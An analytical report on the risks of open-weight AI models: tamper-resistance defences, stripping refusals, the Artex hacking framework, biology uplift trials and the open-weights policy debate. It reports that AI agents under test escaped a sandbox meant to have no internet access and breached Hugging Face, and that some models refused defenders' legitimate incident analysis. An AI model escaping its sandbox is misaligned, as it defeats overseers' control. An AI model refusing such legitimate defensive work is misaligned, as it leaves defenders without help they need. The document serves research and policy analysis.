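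Fine-tuning on the missing sequences, which came from a public database, then restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took $47 to $79 of computing time. By a common rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token), that is at most about 0.4% of the computing used for its original training. The cost of recovery rose with model size, so it would probably be higher for a much larger model.

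### The dispute over filtering

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues argued that the resistance O'Brien's group measured came from the models' parameterisation, the particular numbers that represent a model. In the two-weight model, a = 2 and b = 3 give an output of 6x, and so do a = 6 and b = 1. But a² + b² is 13 in the first case and 37 in the second, so the second version starts to learn almost three times as fast. Large models contain many weights that someone can rescale in a similar way, with little computation and without changing any answer. A model may therefore relearn slowly because of the particular numbers that represent it, even if no knowledge is missing.

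Rosati and colleagues tested this on O'Brien's models. They fine-tuned each one on 1,172 multiple-choice biology questions, then tested it on 100 others. The table shows averages of three runs, except the last column, which gives medians.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions | Steps to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
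| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

The last row is the strongest evidence against the claim that slow relearning proves a model lacks the knowledge. Rescaling made the unfiltered model look more tamper-resistant than the filtered one, even though the unfiltered model had been trained on all the dangerous material. The third row is less decisive because the rescaled filtered model caught up on the training questions but closed only about 9 points of a 15-point gap on new ones.

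Rosati and colleagues say in their introduction that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance, but in their discussion they make the milder claim that missing information alone cannot guarantee slow recovery, though filtering may still be useful. Their experiment supports only the milder claim. With 100 test questions, chance could shift a score by up to about 10 points. They also didn't try to speed up the unfiltered model, which might have made it the faster of the two again. An attacker would choose the fastest version available, so a fair test would compare the fastest filtered model with the fastest unfiltered one.

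The attack also lasted 293 steps instead of the original's 10,000, and trained the models on test questions instead of scientific text. O'Brien and colleagues had noticed that one of their own attacks raised scores on multiple-choice questions but not on questions without listed answers. They suspected that the models were learning how to take multiple-choice tests, which could also explain some of the gains in the table.

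In November, Tse and colleagues nevertheless ranked filtering among the most durable defences, citing three studies from 2025 that all predate the objection. One of these studies filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text. When O'Brien and colleagues tested its models, those trained on filtered text did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than those trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien's group suspects that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not for tendencies such as abusiveness.

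Filtering also suits some dual-use subjects better than others. A developer can filter out specialised virology with little effect on most customers, but Bengio and colleagues point out that the coding skills that help attackers are also highly valuable for legitimate work.

### Adding suppression to the filter

A filter always misses something, and a model learns part of what the developer removed from related subjects. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) therefore uses some of the removed documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting them. Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to about 1 billion parameters.

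The table shows how much medical text each of their largest models needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

| Defence | Tokens needed to recover | Compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million | 1 |
| The same filter, then unlearning with RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 times |
| Filtering individual medical tokens | 0.23 million | 2.2 times |
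| Filtering whole documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million | 20 times |

The advantage of suppression grew with model size, from three times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the original training text. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the fine-tuning, the suppressed model ended up at least as good at answering medical questions as the one with token filtering. They gave the attacker the best learning speed for each model. This answers only part of Rosati's objection, because rescaling can speed up learning in some parts of a model and slow it down in others.

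Filtering alone lasted only 100,000 tokens here, compared with 305 million in O'Brien's experiment. The two experiments used different models, subjects and definitions of recovery. A model may learn to predict medical prose partly by picking up its vocabulary and style, which probably takes less data than learning enough facts to pass a test. Developers who quote a durability figure should therefore say what the attacker had to achieve.

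Other researchers try to confine dangerous knowledge to a small set of weights during training, so that the developer can remove those weights before release. The developer could then publish the reduced model and keep the full one for vetted users. Tse and colleagues say researchers have demonstrated the method only at small scale.

### Knowledge supplied later

Even a perfect filter controls only what a model has memorised. A user can give the model a scientific paper, or connect it to a search tool that finds one. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer after reading the right abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Tse and colleagues acknowledge the same limit.

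Circuit breaking helped because it disrupts the model's handling of the subject wherever the information comes from. Filtered models with circuit breaking often failed to answer even when given the abstract. But no model's safeguards held up when it was fine-tuned and then given the same test with abstracts.

These questions only required a model to find a stated fact. They do not show whether a filtered model could combine many papers into a workable plan or solve a practical problem that no paper describes. Filtering might still slow an attacker down on those tasks, but a developer would have to test that separately.

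### Watermarks and fingerprints

Marks in a model or its output may help investigators trace a copy, but they do not stop anyone from using it. A text watermark makes a model favour certain tokens in a pattern that a detector can recognise. If the watermark favours half of all tokens, a 200-token passage written by a person would contain about 100 of them, give or take 7. A watermarked model might produce 140, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

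A host can add a watermark as it generates text, but someone running a copy can skip that step. Developers can train one into the weights instead, although fine-tuning or editing can remove it. Bengio and colleagues warn that people can also forge watermarks, so a mark does not prove that a particular model wrote a text.

A fingerprint identifies a model rather than the text it produces. One example is the secret phrase Banerjee suggested for recognising stolen weights. Researchers can also examine a modified model to infer which original it came from, and this could help a website find altered versions of a model it has taken down. Tse and colleagues say that people can defeat these techniques with some effort, but that the techniques make anonymous misuse harder.

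Tracing a copy to its original does not identify the person who misused it, since anyone could have downloaded a published model. Fingerprints could be more useful for tracing leaks. If a developer gave each approved recipient a slightly different version, it might be able to tell whose version leaked. As with the secret phrase, this works only if the developer can examine the copy or its answers.

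### What to assume before release

Testing a model only as released shows the minimum an attacker could do with it. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers tamper with the model before release and measure the most harmful ability they can get out of it. Developers should assume that the attacker has removed the refusals and left out the filters, has good data for fine-tuning, and can give the model documents and tools. They should also test these methods in combination, because O'Brien's models withstood some attacks separately but failed when the attacks were combined. They should also look for the form of the weights in which the model relearns fastest, following Rosati's argument.

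Results from a small model are a poor guide to a larger one. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between models with and without safeguards grows with model size. If so, removing the same refusal training from a larger model creates a greater risk.

Tests should also cover what skilled attackers could do, not just typical users. Most people cannot fine-tune a very large model, but one skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else to download.

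## What could people do with unsupervised copies, and what have they done?

Someone who runs their own copy of a model escapes the developer's monitoring. But a copy doesn't provide the computers needed to run it, laboratory skill, dangerous materials or access to victims, so the harm it makes possible depends on which of these an attacker lacks. Investigators have observed some actual misuse, researchers have tested other possibilities under controlled conditions, and the rest is only forecast. The clearest observed cases involve propaganda and sexual imagery. Hackers also use open-weight models heavily, but often through hosted services.

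### What a copy adds and what it lacks

With no host reading the requests, an attacker can state a harmful goal openly instead of splitting it into innocent-looking pieces. They can also fine-tune the copy for one task, run as many instances as their computers allow, and sell an altered version to others.

The absence of bans matters most when an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a method works once in 200 attempts, and a host closes an account after ten suspicious requests. Each account gives the attacker about a 5% chance of success. With a private copy, 1,000 attempts would give a 99% chance. Repeated attempts help a hacker, who can usually see at once whether one has worked. They help much less in biology, where checking an answer may take weeks in a laboratory.

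A copy can explain a laboratory procedure, but its user still has to obtain the materials and carry out the work. A propagandist still needs an audience, and a fraudster needs a way to receive the money. Finding targets is less of an obstacle in hacking, because an agent can search for vulnerable computers by itself.

### How much computing does a copy need?

To run at a useful speed, a model's weights generally have to fit in the memory of the processors. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. A server with eight 141-gigabyte processors has

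8 × 141 = 1,128 gigabytes

The weights fit, leaving 128 gigabytes for the text the model is working on. Such a server costs several hundred thousand dollars, which a small firm could afford but most individuals could not.

The table gives the memory that four models need for their weights alone. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which has about 117 billion parameters, in August 2025.

| Model | Memory at one byte per parameter | 141-gigabyte processors needed | Memory at half a byte per parameter | 141-gigabyte processors needed |
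|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 GB | 1 | 13.5 GB | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 GB | 1 | 58.5 GB | 1 |
| A model with a trillion parameters | 1,000 GB | 8 | 500 GB | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 GB | 20 | 1,400 GB | 10 |

At half a byte per parameter, the smallest of these models also fits on a good home graphics card.

An attacker can rent a server instead of buying one. At an assumed price of $3 per processor per hour, eight processors cost $576 a day. The rental company knows who pays and can close the account, but it doesn't normally check what customers do on its machines. A criminal can also steal computing power. SecurityBrief US reports that Google found an intruder using a victim's cloud account to run AI models and request more graphics hardware.

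Private copies also have a cost disadvantage. A processor can answer many users at once in almost the same time as one, because it reads the weights from memory once for all of them. A busy host spreads its costs over thousands of customers, while a lone user pays for a machine that is mostly idle. An attacker who can find a permissive host has little financial reason to run a private copy.

Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. This barrier hardly exists for smaller models.

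### One skilled group can serve many users

People can easily find models already modified not to refuse requests. According to CBS News, Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", a word for such versions. Many may be versions of the same few originals, and a listing doesn't show what people use the model for. Researchers also use such models to study safeguards.

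Few people can run a very large altered model at home, so a criminal group might host it and sell access. If altering the model cost $10,000 and the group had 1,000 customers, each customer's share would be $10. But the group would then have servers, payment records and regular customers that police could trace. Unskilled users can get the smaller models without leaving such a trail.

### Marginal risk

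The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds to what existing models and tools already allow:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If a release raised the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm would rise to $45 million, so the marginal risk would be $25 million. If a similar model were already available, the release might raise the figures only to 1,050 attempts and 2.1%, and the marginal risk would be about $2 million.

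How much harm a new open-weight model adds depends on what it is compared with. It adds less when attackers can easily get past the safeguards on closed models than when those models are well protected. Comparing each release only with the previous open-weight model can also hide a large total increase. If ten successive releases each raised the harm by 10%, it would grow from $20 million to about $52 million, although every developer could truthfully say that its own model had added little.

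### Cyberattacks and Artex

The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed models on cybersecurity tasks. If that is still true, the best open-weight models of December 2026 can do roughly what the best closed models could do between May and August. The gap between particular models can be wider. In 2025 a US government body compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found that the best American model solved 20% to 80% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model, according to Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns*.

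Attackers sometimes prefer a cheap model to the strongest one. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, found scripts and logs showing that hackers affiliated with the Chinese government used DeepSeek at several stages of their attacks. Its researchers told Bloomberg that hackers chose DeepSeek because it was cheap and fairly capable and had weak cybersecurity safeguards (The Straits Times, *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*). They had seen no incidents involving the more powerful Kimi K3, which they thought was too expensive for hackers to run. The firm also says that state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after adopting AI, but AI may not have caused the whole increase.

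The best-known hacking tool of 2026 is Artex, which a Chinese security engineer published on GitHub in July for testing network defences. The user sets a goal, and a planning program divides the intrusion into tasks for several AI agents. The engineer withdrew the code in October after criminals and spies began using it, but copies still circulate.

Microsoft has observed financially motivated groups and groups linked to China and North Korea using Artex. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026), the company found no new attack techniques in it. Its advantage is speed. In one campaign, a group linked to the Chinese state went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The tool is also easy for an attentive defender to notice. The same group set off more than 151,000 failed logins in one run. The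 UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that future tools of this kind may be designed to be harder to detect.

The number of targets a group attacks can overstate its success. CrowdStrike found that a China-linked group it calls Vapor Panda had used Artex against more than 200 organisations in under a fortnight, with a person directing the work throughout. CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at only nine of them, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

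The planning agents in one of these intrusions processed about 1.4 billion input tokens. At a hypothetical 5,000 tokens a second, a private server would need about 78 hours to process that many, or less if it reused earlier computation. An attacker would therefore need many servers to match the speed of a large hosted service.

### Which model was behind the attacks?

On 4 December 2026 The New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were "most likely responsible" for several attacks that used an advanced AI hacking tool to break into US government systems, including networks used by the CIA and the FBI (quoted in Political Wire's *China Hacked Several U.S. Agencies*, 2026). Officials were quite confident that China-linked hackers had entered an unclassified system that the CIA and other agencies use to analyse public information. They also thought hackers had probably used the AI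 tool Artex against the FBI's National Crime Information Center, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026).

Investigators had not established how far the intruders got. El Español's *EEUU investiga si hackers vinculados a China piratearon* (2026) explains that officials and experts inferred that AI had helped, partly because an unusual number of intrusions happened at the same time. China denied the accusations.

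The accounts of the government breaches identify the tool but not the model. Artex has no model of its own, so the user has to connect it to one, which can be closed or open-weight. In a notice of 13 November, the FBI said that Chinese models were the most common on the attackers' installations it had analysed, with DeepSeek's Flash models well ahead of the rest. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* quotes the FBI's explanation that these models are capable and cheap, and have no observable guardrails when the user describes the work as a security test. DeepSeek is therefore a reasonable guess for the model used in the government breaches, but the accounts don't confirm it.

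Even if the model was DeepSeek, the hackers may not have run a copy themselves. In the attacks on South Korean banks in September and October, the attacker's main model was DeepSeek v4.1-flash. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) describes the campaign's infrastructure, and Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike thinks the attacker probably reached the model through a reseller. DeepSeek could have checked the requests if the reseller passed them on to it, but if the reseller ran the published weights, only the reseller could have checked them.

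News reports also said that the attacker used Claude, but a tool's name in an attacker's files doesn't reliably identify the model. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can work with other companies' models, and CrowdStrike found that the attacker had connected some sessions to GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6.

Attackers can also steal access to hosted models. Amazon recorded an Artex campaign in which attackers stole keys to such models and used them to pay for the search for more, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*.

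Firmer evidence of private copies comes from a server belonging to Kimsuky, a North Korean espionage group. Genians, a South Korean security company, examined the server and found traces of three programs for running models locally and a database for searching a collection of documents with such a model. The group may have wanted to keep the documents away from an outside host. Genians found no sign that Kimsuky had trained a model, and judged that the group was still learning how to use AI in its operations.

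| Case | Model | Was it an unsupervised copy? |
|---|---|---|
| US government systems | Not identified | Unknown |
| South Korean banks | Mainly DeepSeek v4.1-flash | Unclear, because the attacker probably used a reseller |
| Vapor Panda | Mainly DeepSeek, with a commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify | Unknown |
| Kimsuky | Models run with three local programs | Yes, but no known attack depended on it |

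Artex is therefore good evidence that AI speeds up hacking and that attackers like cheap models with weak safeguards. It tells us less about what releasing weights adds, since the Chinese group that used Claude for espionage in 2025 got much the same kind of help from a closed model. A defender of open release could argue that these attacks would have happened anyway, but attackers who lose access to one host can move to another that runs the same published weights, an advantage they wouldn't have with a closed model.

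### Biology: what testers have found

OpenAI carried out the best-known test of marginal risk before it released gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They removed its refusals and trained it further on biology tasks with web browsing and on hacking challenges with coding tools.

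The altered model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the level of danger OpenAI classed as "High". It was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, and not substantially better at hacking.

This is a better test than measuring the model as released, because it includes changes that a capable attacker would make. OpenAI also had more computing power and expertise than most attackers. But the company was judging its own product, and another team might have found better training data or methods. The result applies to one model from August 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

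Public evidence on the newer models is weaker. In 2026 the security company Mindgard spent a week getting past the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi 2.6, a leading open-weight model. CBS News reports that the model then produced instructions for making chemical weapons and offered a plan for a biological attack. The same model had refused most of the harmless protein-design requests in *RefusalBench*, so its safeguards can block legitimate scientists without stopping a determined attacker. Experts would have to check whether the instructions were correct and whether they went beyond what a good literature search would find.

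Tests on people come closer to measuring uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial that the research group Active Site ran with 153 novices in summer 2025. Some participants could use AI models and the internet, while the others had only the internet. Both groups tried to complete laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus.

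| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed the core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |

The trial found no sign that AI helped novices complete the whole sequence. Its results also make a very large effect unlikely, at least for those models and participants. If AI had raised the completion rate to 30%, about 23 people in the AI group would have finished, but only four did.

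The trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to about 6 points better, so the results are compatible with AI nearly doubling the completion rate. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% would require about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as this trial had.

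There were some signs of a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of those differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others.

The result does not show what newer models can do. Open-weight models have lagged several months behind closed ones, so by the end of 2026 anyone could probably download a model at least as capable as those in the trial. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills that novices lacked and might gain more from a model's advice.

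Written tests have produced more worrying results. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recovering a virus with a model's help as with the internet alone. The two results are compatible, because writing a plan doesn't require the manual skill and patience needed to carry it out.

The claim that open-weight models will let novices make biological weapons therefore remains a forecast. No publicly documented biological attack has depended on an unsupervised copy. This is somewhat reassuring, but such attacks are so rare that a few years without one would be likely even if the risk had risen considerably. If the chance of an attack had risen from 1% to 5% a year, there would still be about a 90% chance of two years passing without one.

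### Sexual imagery, fraud and influence operations

Misuse of copies is best documented for sexual imagery. Image models are often small enough for a home computer, the user needs no special materials, and a single person can do the harm. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found almost 35,000 publicly downloadable versions of image models that people had altered to depict particular individuals, 96% of them versions depicting women. Users had downloaded these versions nearly 15 million times since late 2022, so a few people with some skill had supplied a very large number of users. The download count doesn't show how many images people made or how many were sexual, but the descriptions of many versions said they were intended for making sexual images.

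The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, found 3,440 AI-generated videos of abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Better detection might explain part of the increase, but is unlikely to explain most of it. The count doesn't show which models the offenders used.

Fraud is harder to trace to a particular kind of model. Bengio and colleagues consider the use of AI in scams well documented, but found little systematic data on how common or severe it is. Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency payments, estimated in its *2026 Crypto Crime Report* that scam operations linked by payments to sellers of AI tools took in $3.2 million on average, compared with $719,000 for those without such links. AI may have made the scams more profitable, but large operations are also more likely to buy AI tools.

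In the Artex campaigns that Amazon recorded, attackers also used live deepfakes to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. Neither observation shows whether the criminals ran the models themselves. Scam text looks much like ordinary business correspondence, so a hosted model may write it without raising suspicion. An open-weight release therefore adds less to the risk of simple fraud.

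A Russian propaganda network is a clear case of self-run copies being used for influence operations. Recorded Future, an American security company, reported in *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) that the network was running its own uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3. The network had added at least 200 fake news websites that year. Running the model itself avoided the risk that an American company would notice the work and close its account. But the number of websites doesn't show how many people read the articles or changed their opinions because of them.

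Experiments show that even small models can persuade people who do pay attention. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with various models. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B specifically to persuade, it became about as persuasive as GPT-4o, a far larger closed model. Being able to train a model for a specific task like this is one of the main advantages of having its weights. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

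The participants had agreed to hold a conversation, which a propagandist can't count on. Bengio and colleagues also report that AI-written content can be as effective as human writing in experiments. Experiments like these can't show whether such content has changed the result of an election, which is much harder to determine.

### What states, criminal groups and lone actors gain

The same copy is worth different things to different attackers, because they start with different resources.

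| Attacker | What a copy mainly adds | What still limits them | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Secrecy, and a model trained for their own purposes | Little in hacking; practical laboratory problems in biology | Observed: Kimsuky's local models and the Russian propaganda network. Forecast: specialised models for major attacks |
| Criminal groups | Freedom from bans, and something to sell | Computing costs, and the need to collect money without being caught | Observed: heavy use of open-weight models with Artex, though often with no proof of a private copy |
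| Lone actors | Advice and technical skill they lack | Money, practical experience, and computers for the largest models | Observed: altered image models. Tested: no clear benefit for novices in the laboratory. Forecast: biological attacks |

States already employ skilled hackers and scientists, so basic advice is worth little to them. They have more to gain from hiding their work, since a host that reads a spy's requests may learn the spy's targets and methods. They can also afford the computers and staff to fine-tune a large model. Even so, hackers working for China have used hosted American models when these were more useful, so some states evidently accept the risk of discovery.

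Criminal groups want a good return, so they will probably use a cheap hosted model until bans cost them more than the computers needed to run a copy. Better monitoring of hosted models might therefore increase the use of copies. This forecast fits TeamT5's account of why hackers prefer DeepSeek to better-protected Western models.

Lone actors could gain the most relative to what they can do unaided. The suspect in the South Korean bank attacks may be a 26-year-old working alone, according to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools*. A man who answered the phone number found in the investigation said he knew nothing about the matter. Shinhan Bank alone reported that the attacks had exposed the data of about 25,000 customers. If CrowdStrike is right about the suspect, one person used Artex and a few inexpensive models to carry out attacks that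 would once have looked like the work of a team.

Computer crime suits a lone actor because the whole attack can be carried out on a computer. Making a biological weapon would still require successful laboratory work, and 144 of the 153 novices in the trial failed to complete the core laboratory tasks.

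## Does wide access help attackers or defenders more, and what follows for release?

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, the platform for sharing models. They had escaped from a test environment that should have had no internet access. Hugging Face's investigators were able to use an open-weight Chinese model to analyse the attack, whereas leading American models mostly refused to help. The case shows that open weights can be useful in an emergency. Whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers depends on how quickly people can repair the weaknesses attackers exploit, which differs greatly between software and biology.

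### What the investigators needed

The agents got in with a malicious dataset that ran code on one of Hugging Face's machines. They then collected passwords and other credentials and moved into several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to an AI system that sorts the company's security alerts. To work out what the intruders had done, staff needed a model to read a log of more than 17,000 events, full of attack commands and exploit code. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus and Fable models refused a large part of this work. Hugging Face switched to Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and estimates that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

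A classifier that reads only the request is unlikely to judge such a case correctly, because the evidence investigators must examine is the attack itself. A refusal that delays an ordinary user by a minute can do much more harm to a company under attack. A host that estimates the harm from false alarms by looking at ordinary users will therefore underestimate the harm to defenders.

Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept stolen credentials and attack data from leaving the company. An account vetted in advance might have prevented the refusals, but staff would still have had to send that data to an outside host. Hugging Face says the experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, but it advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

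The Hugging Face breach is poor evidence about open weights, because the attackers were OpenAI's unpublished or closed models. McKerchar, in *When the "attacker" is an AI agent*, points out that OpenAI had relaxed the models' guardrails to measure their full hacking ability, so the breach doesn't show that the safeguards on its public service failed either. But a developer's control over a closed model is of little use if nobody monitors the model. Forlini cites a Reuters report that OpenAI realised its models were responsible only after Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July.

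One investigation cannot show whether attackers or defenders gain more from open weights. That would also require counting the attackers who used GLM-5.2 and similar models, and comparing the damage they did with the damage defenders prevented. Hugging Face is an unusual defender because it has the hardware and staff to run a large model, and its business depends on people sharing open ones.

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, drew the broader conclusion that there is no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform without refusal (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). He is right where an open-weight model does the task equally well and attackers can easily use it. But a closed model's refusal still has some value if that model does the task better, or if the attacker lacks the computers to run the open-weight one.

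### How many machines stay unpatched?

Whether a new ability to find software flaws favours defenders depends largely on how fast someone can write a patch, whether that patch protects everyone, and how many machines still lack it when attackers gain the same ability. Software does well on the first two, because maintainers can write a patch once and copy it at almost no cost. The main difficulty is getting people to install it.

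Suppose defenders get a capable model L days before attackers do, and need D days to find and patch a flaw. Every h days after that, half of the remaining machines install the patch. If L is greater than D, then when the attackers arrive,

share unpatched = 0.5^((L − D) ÷ h)

The table assumes 100,000 vulnerable machines and a head start of 120 days. The figures are invented, except for the 90 days for repairs, which is the usual period.

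| Days to write the patch | Days for half the remaining machines to install it | Machines still unpatched |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 30 | 50,000 |
| 30 | 30 | 12,500 |
| 90 | 10 | 12,500 |
| 30 | 10 | About 200 |

Faster patching or faster installation alone leaves a quarter as many machines unpatched as in the first row, but the two together leave only about one in 250. A head start is therefore worth much more to defenders who have prepared to use it.

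Even the last row leaves a problem, because an attacker often needs only one way in. If 0.2% of machines are unpatched and these are spread at random, a company with 1,000 machines has about an 86% chance of having at least one that is open to attack. Some devices also never get a patch, because the manufacturer has stopped supporting them or the owner doesn't know they need one.

A head start of 120 days is realistic for 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, had cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. That lag of about four months agrees with the earlier estimates.

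Repairing software flaws is currently much slower than finding them, as Anthropic's scan of open-source software showed in the spring. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai has since listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. If anyone can find flaws at this rate, wide access probably helps attackers more at first. It could help defenders more later, because each installed patch removes a flaw for good, but only if maintainers repair flaws faster than programmers add new ones.

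Ordinary security also limits what an attacker can do with a flaw. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the techniques in the Hugging Face breach as mundane and argues that AI mainly makes attacks faster, larger and cheaper. If so, familiar measures such as isolating systems and replacing exposed passwords will still work, though defenders will have less time to apply them.

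### Why biology is different

A vaccine can't be sent out overnight like a software patch, because developers have to design it, test it on people, manufacture it and deliver a dose to each person. A contagious virus also spreads without further work by the attacker, whereas an exploit affects only the machines the attacker reaches. If nothing slowed it, an outbreak that began with 100 infected people and doubled every five days would infect about 105 million people after 100 days, and few vaccines could be ready in that time.

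Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes this asymmetry central to his case for caution. In a post published by Anthropic, he worries that sufficiently capable models may be able to quickly weaponise pandemic-level viruses using widely available materials. He argues that defence would take several years at best, even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped up COVID-19 vaccine development.

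The first half of his argument is a forecast, and it could prove wrong. Biological attackers still have to do difficult laboratory work, and novices in the largest trial so far got no clear help from AI with the whole sequence of laboratory steps. Some defences also work before anyone has identified the virus, such as masks, better ventilation and checks on the sale of dangerous genetic material. But if the forecast proves correct, giving everyone the same model would not restore the balance, because defenders lack time, factories and clinical trials more than they lack advice.

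Other harms have a different balance again, as the table shows for sexual images.

| | Software flaw | Pandemic virus | Fake sexual image of a real person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to build a defence | Hours to months | Months to years | A website can remove a copy quickly, but others may remain |
| Does one repair protect everyone? | Yes, once they install it | No, each person needs a dose | No, each victim has to pursue each image |
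| Who stays exposed? | Owners of unpatched machines | At first, nearly everyone | Anyone whose photo is online |
| What wide access gives defenders | A way to find and fix flaws | Help with research | Very little |

The same weights may help network defenders and also help people abuse strangers, so a developer has to judge separately, for each dangerous ability, whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more. It then has to make one decision about releasing the weights, because it can't publish them for some purposes only.

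### The case for open weights

On 24 July 2026, less than two weeks after the breach ended, technology companies published a letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. The letter had 77 signatories at first, according to PPC Land, and 235 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed within days, even though they mostly offer closed models, but that Anthropic did not.

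Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) admits that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. Its signatories argue that closed models are not inherently safe either, because they can be stolen or can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. If everyone depends on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure. Open weights let many teams look for weaknesses and build safeguards, as programmers do with open-source software. The signatories want protections that respond to demonstrated harms, and public money for computing and shared testing tools.

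The comparison with open-source software is only partly convincing. A programmer who finds a flaw in open code can often see the faulty line and correct it, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. Users of a program also want the corrected version, whereas someone misusing a model wants to keep the uncorrected one. Open weights do help researchers discover how safeguards fail, but the resulting improvements mainly protect future models and the users who choose to install them.

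The signatories' point about single points of failure is stronger, as the sudden suspension of Fable 5 in June showed.

Their argument that defenders need models as good as the attackers' is also sound, but it doesn't by itself show that everyone needs the weights. Developers could give vetted defenders access to closed models. A supporter of open weights could reply that vetting leaves out volunteers and small firms, and that a developer or government can withdraw permission. The strength of that reply depends on how well the access schemes work.

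### Amodei's response

Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models and considered harmless ones a public good. He also opposes stopping American businesses from using Chinese models, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be spies or terrorists. But he rejects the assumption that openness makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

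Anthropic instead supports tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt. Amodei says the tests would need to be global to work, and that China might cooperate on biological weapons because it would be in danger too.

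Both sides in this dispute have commercial interests. Anthropic sells closed models, and Sacks accuses the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. Many signatories sell chips or cloud computing, or build products on models they can download for free. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but warns that restrictions may favour large AI companies and won't keep sophisticated actors from getting advanced capabilities. It wants regulators to consider capability, risk and enforceable controls, not just openness.

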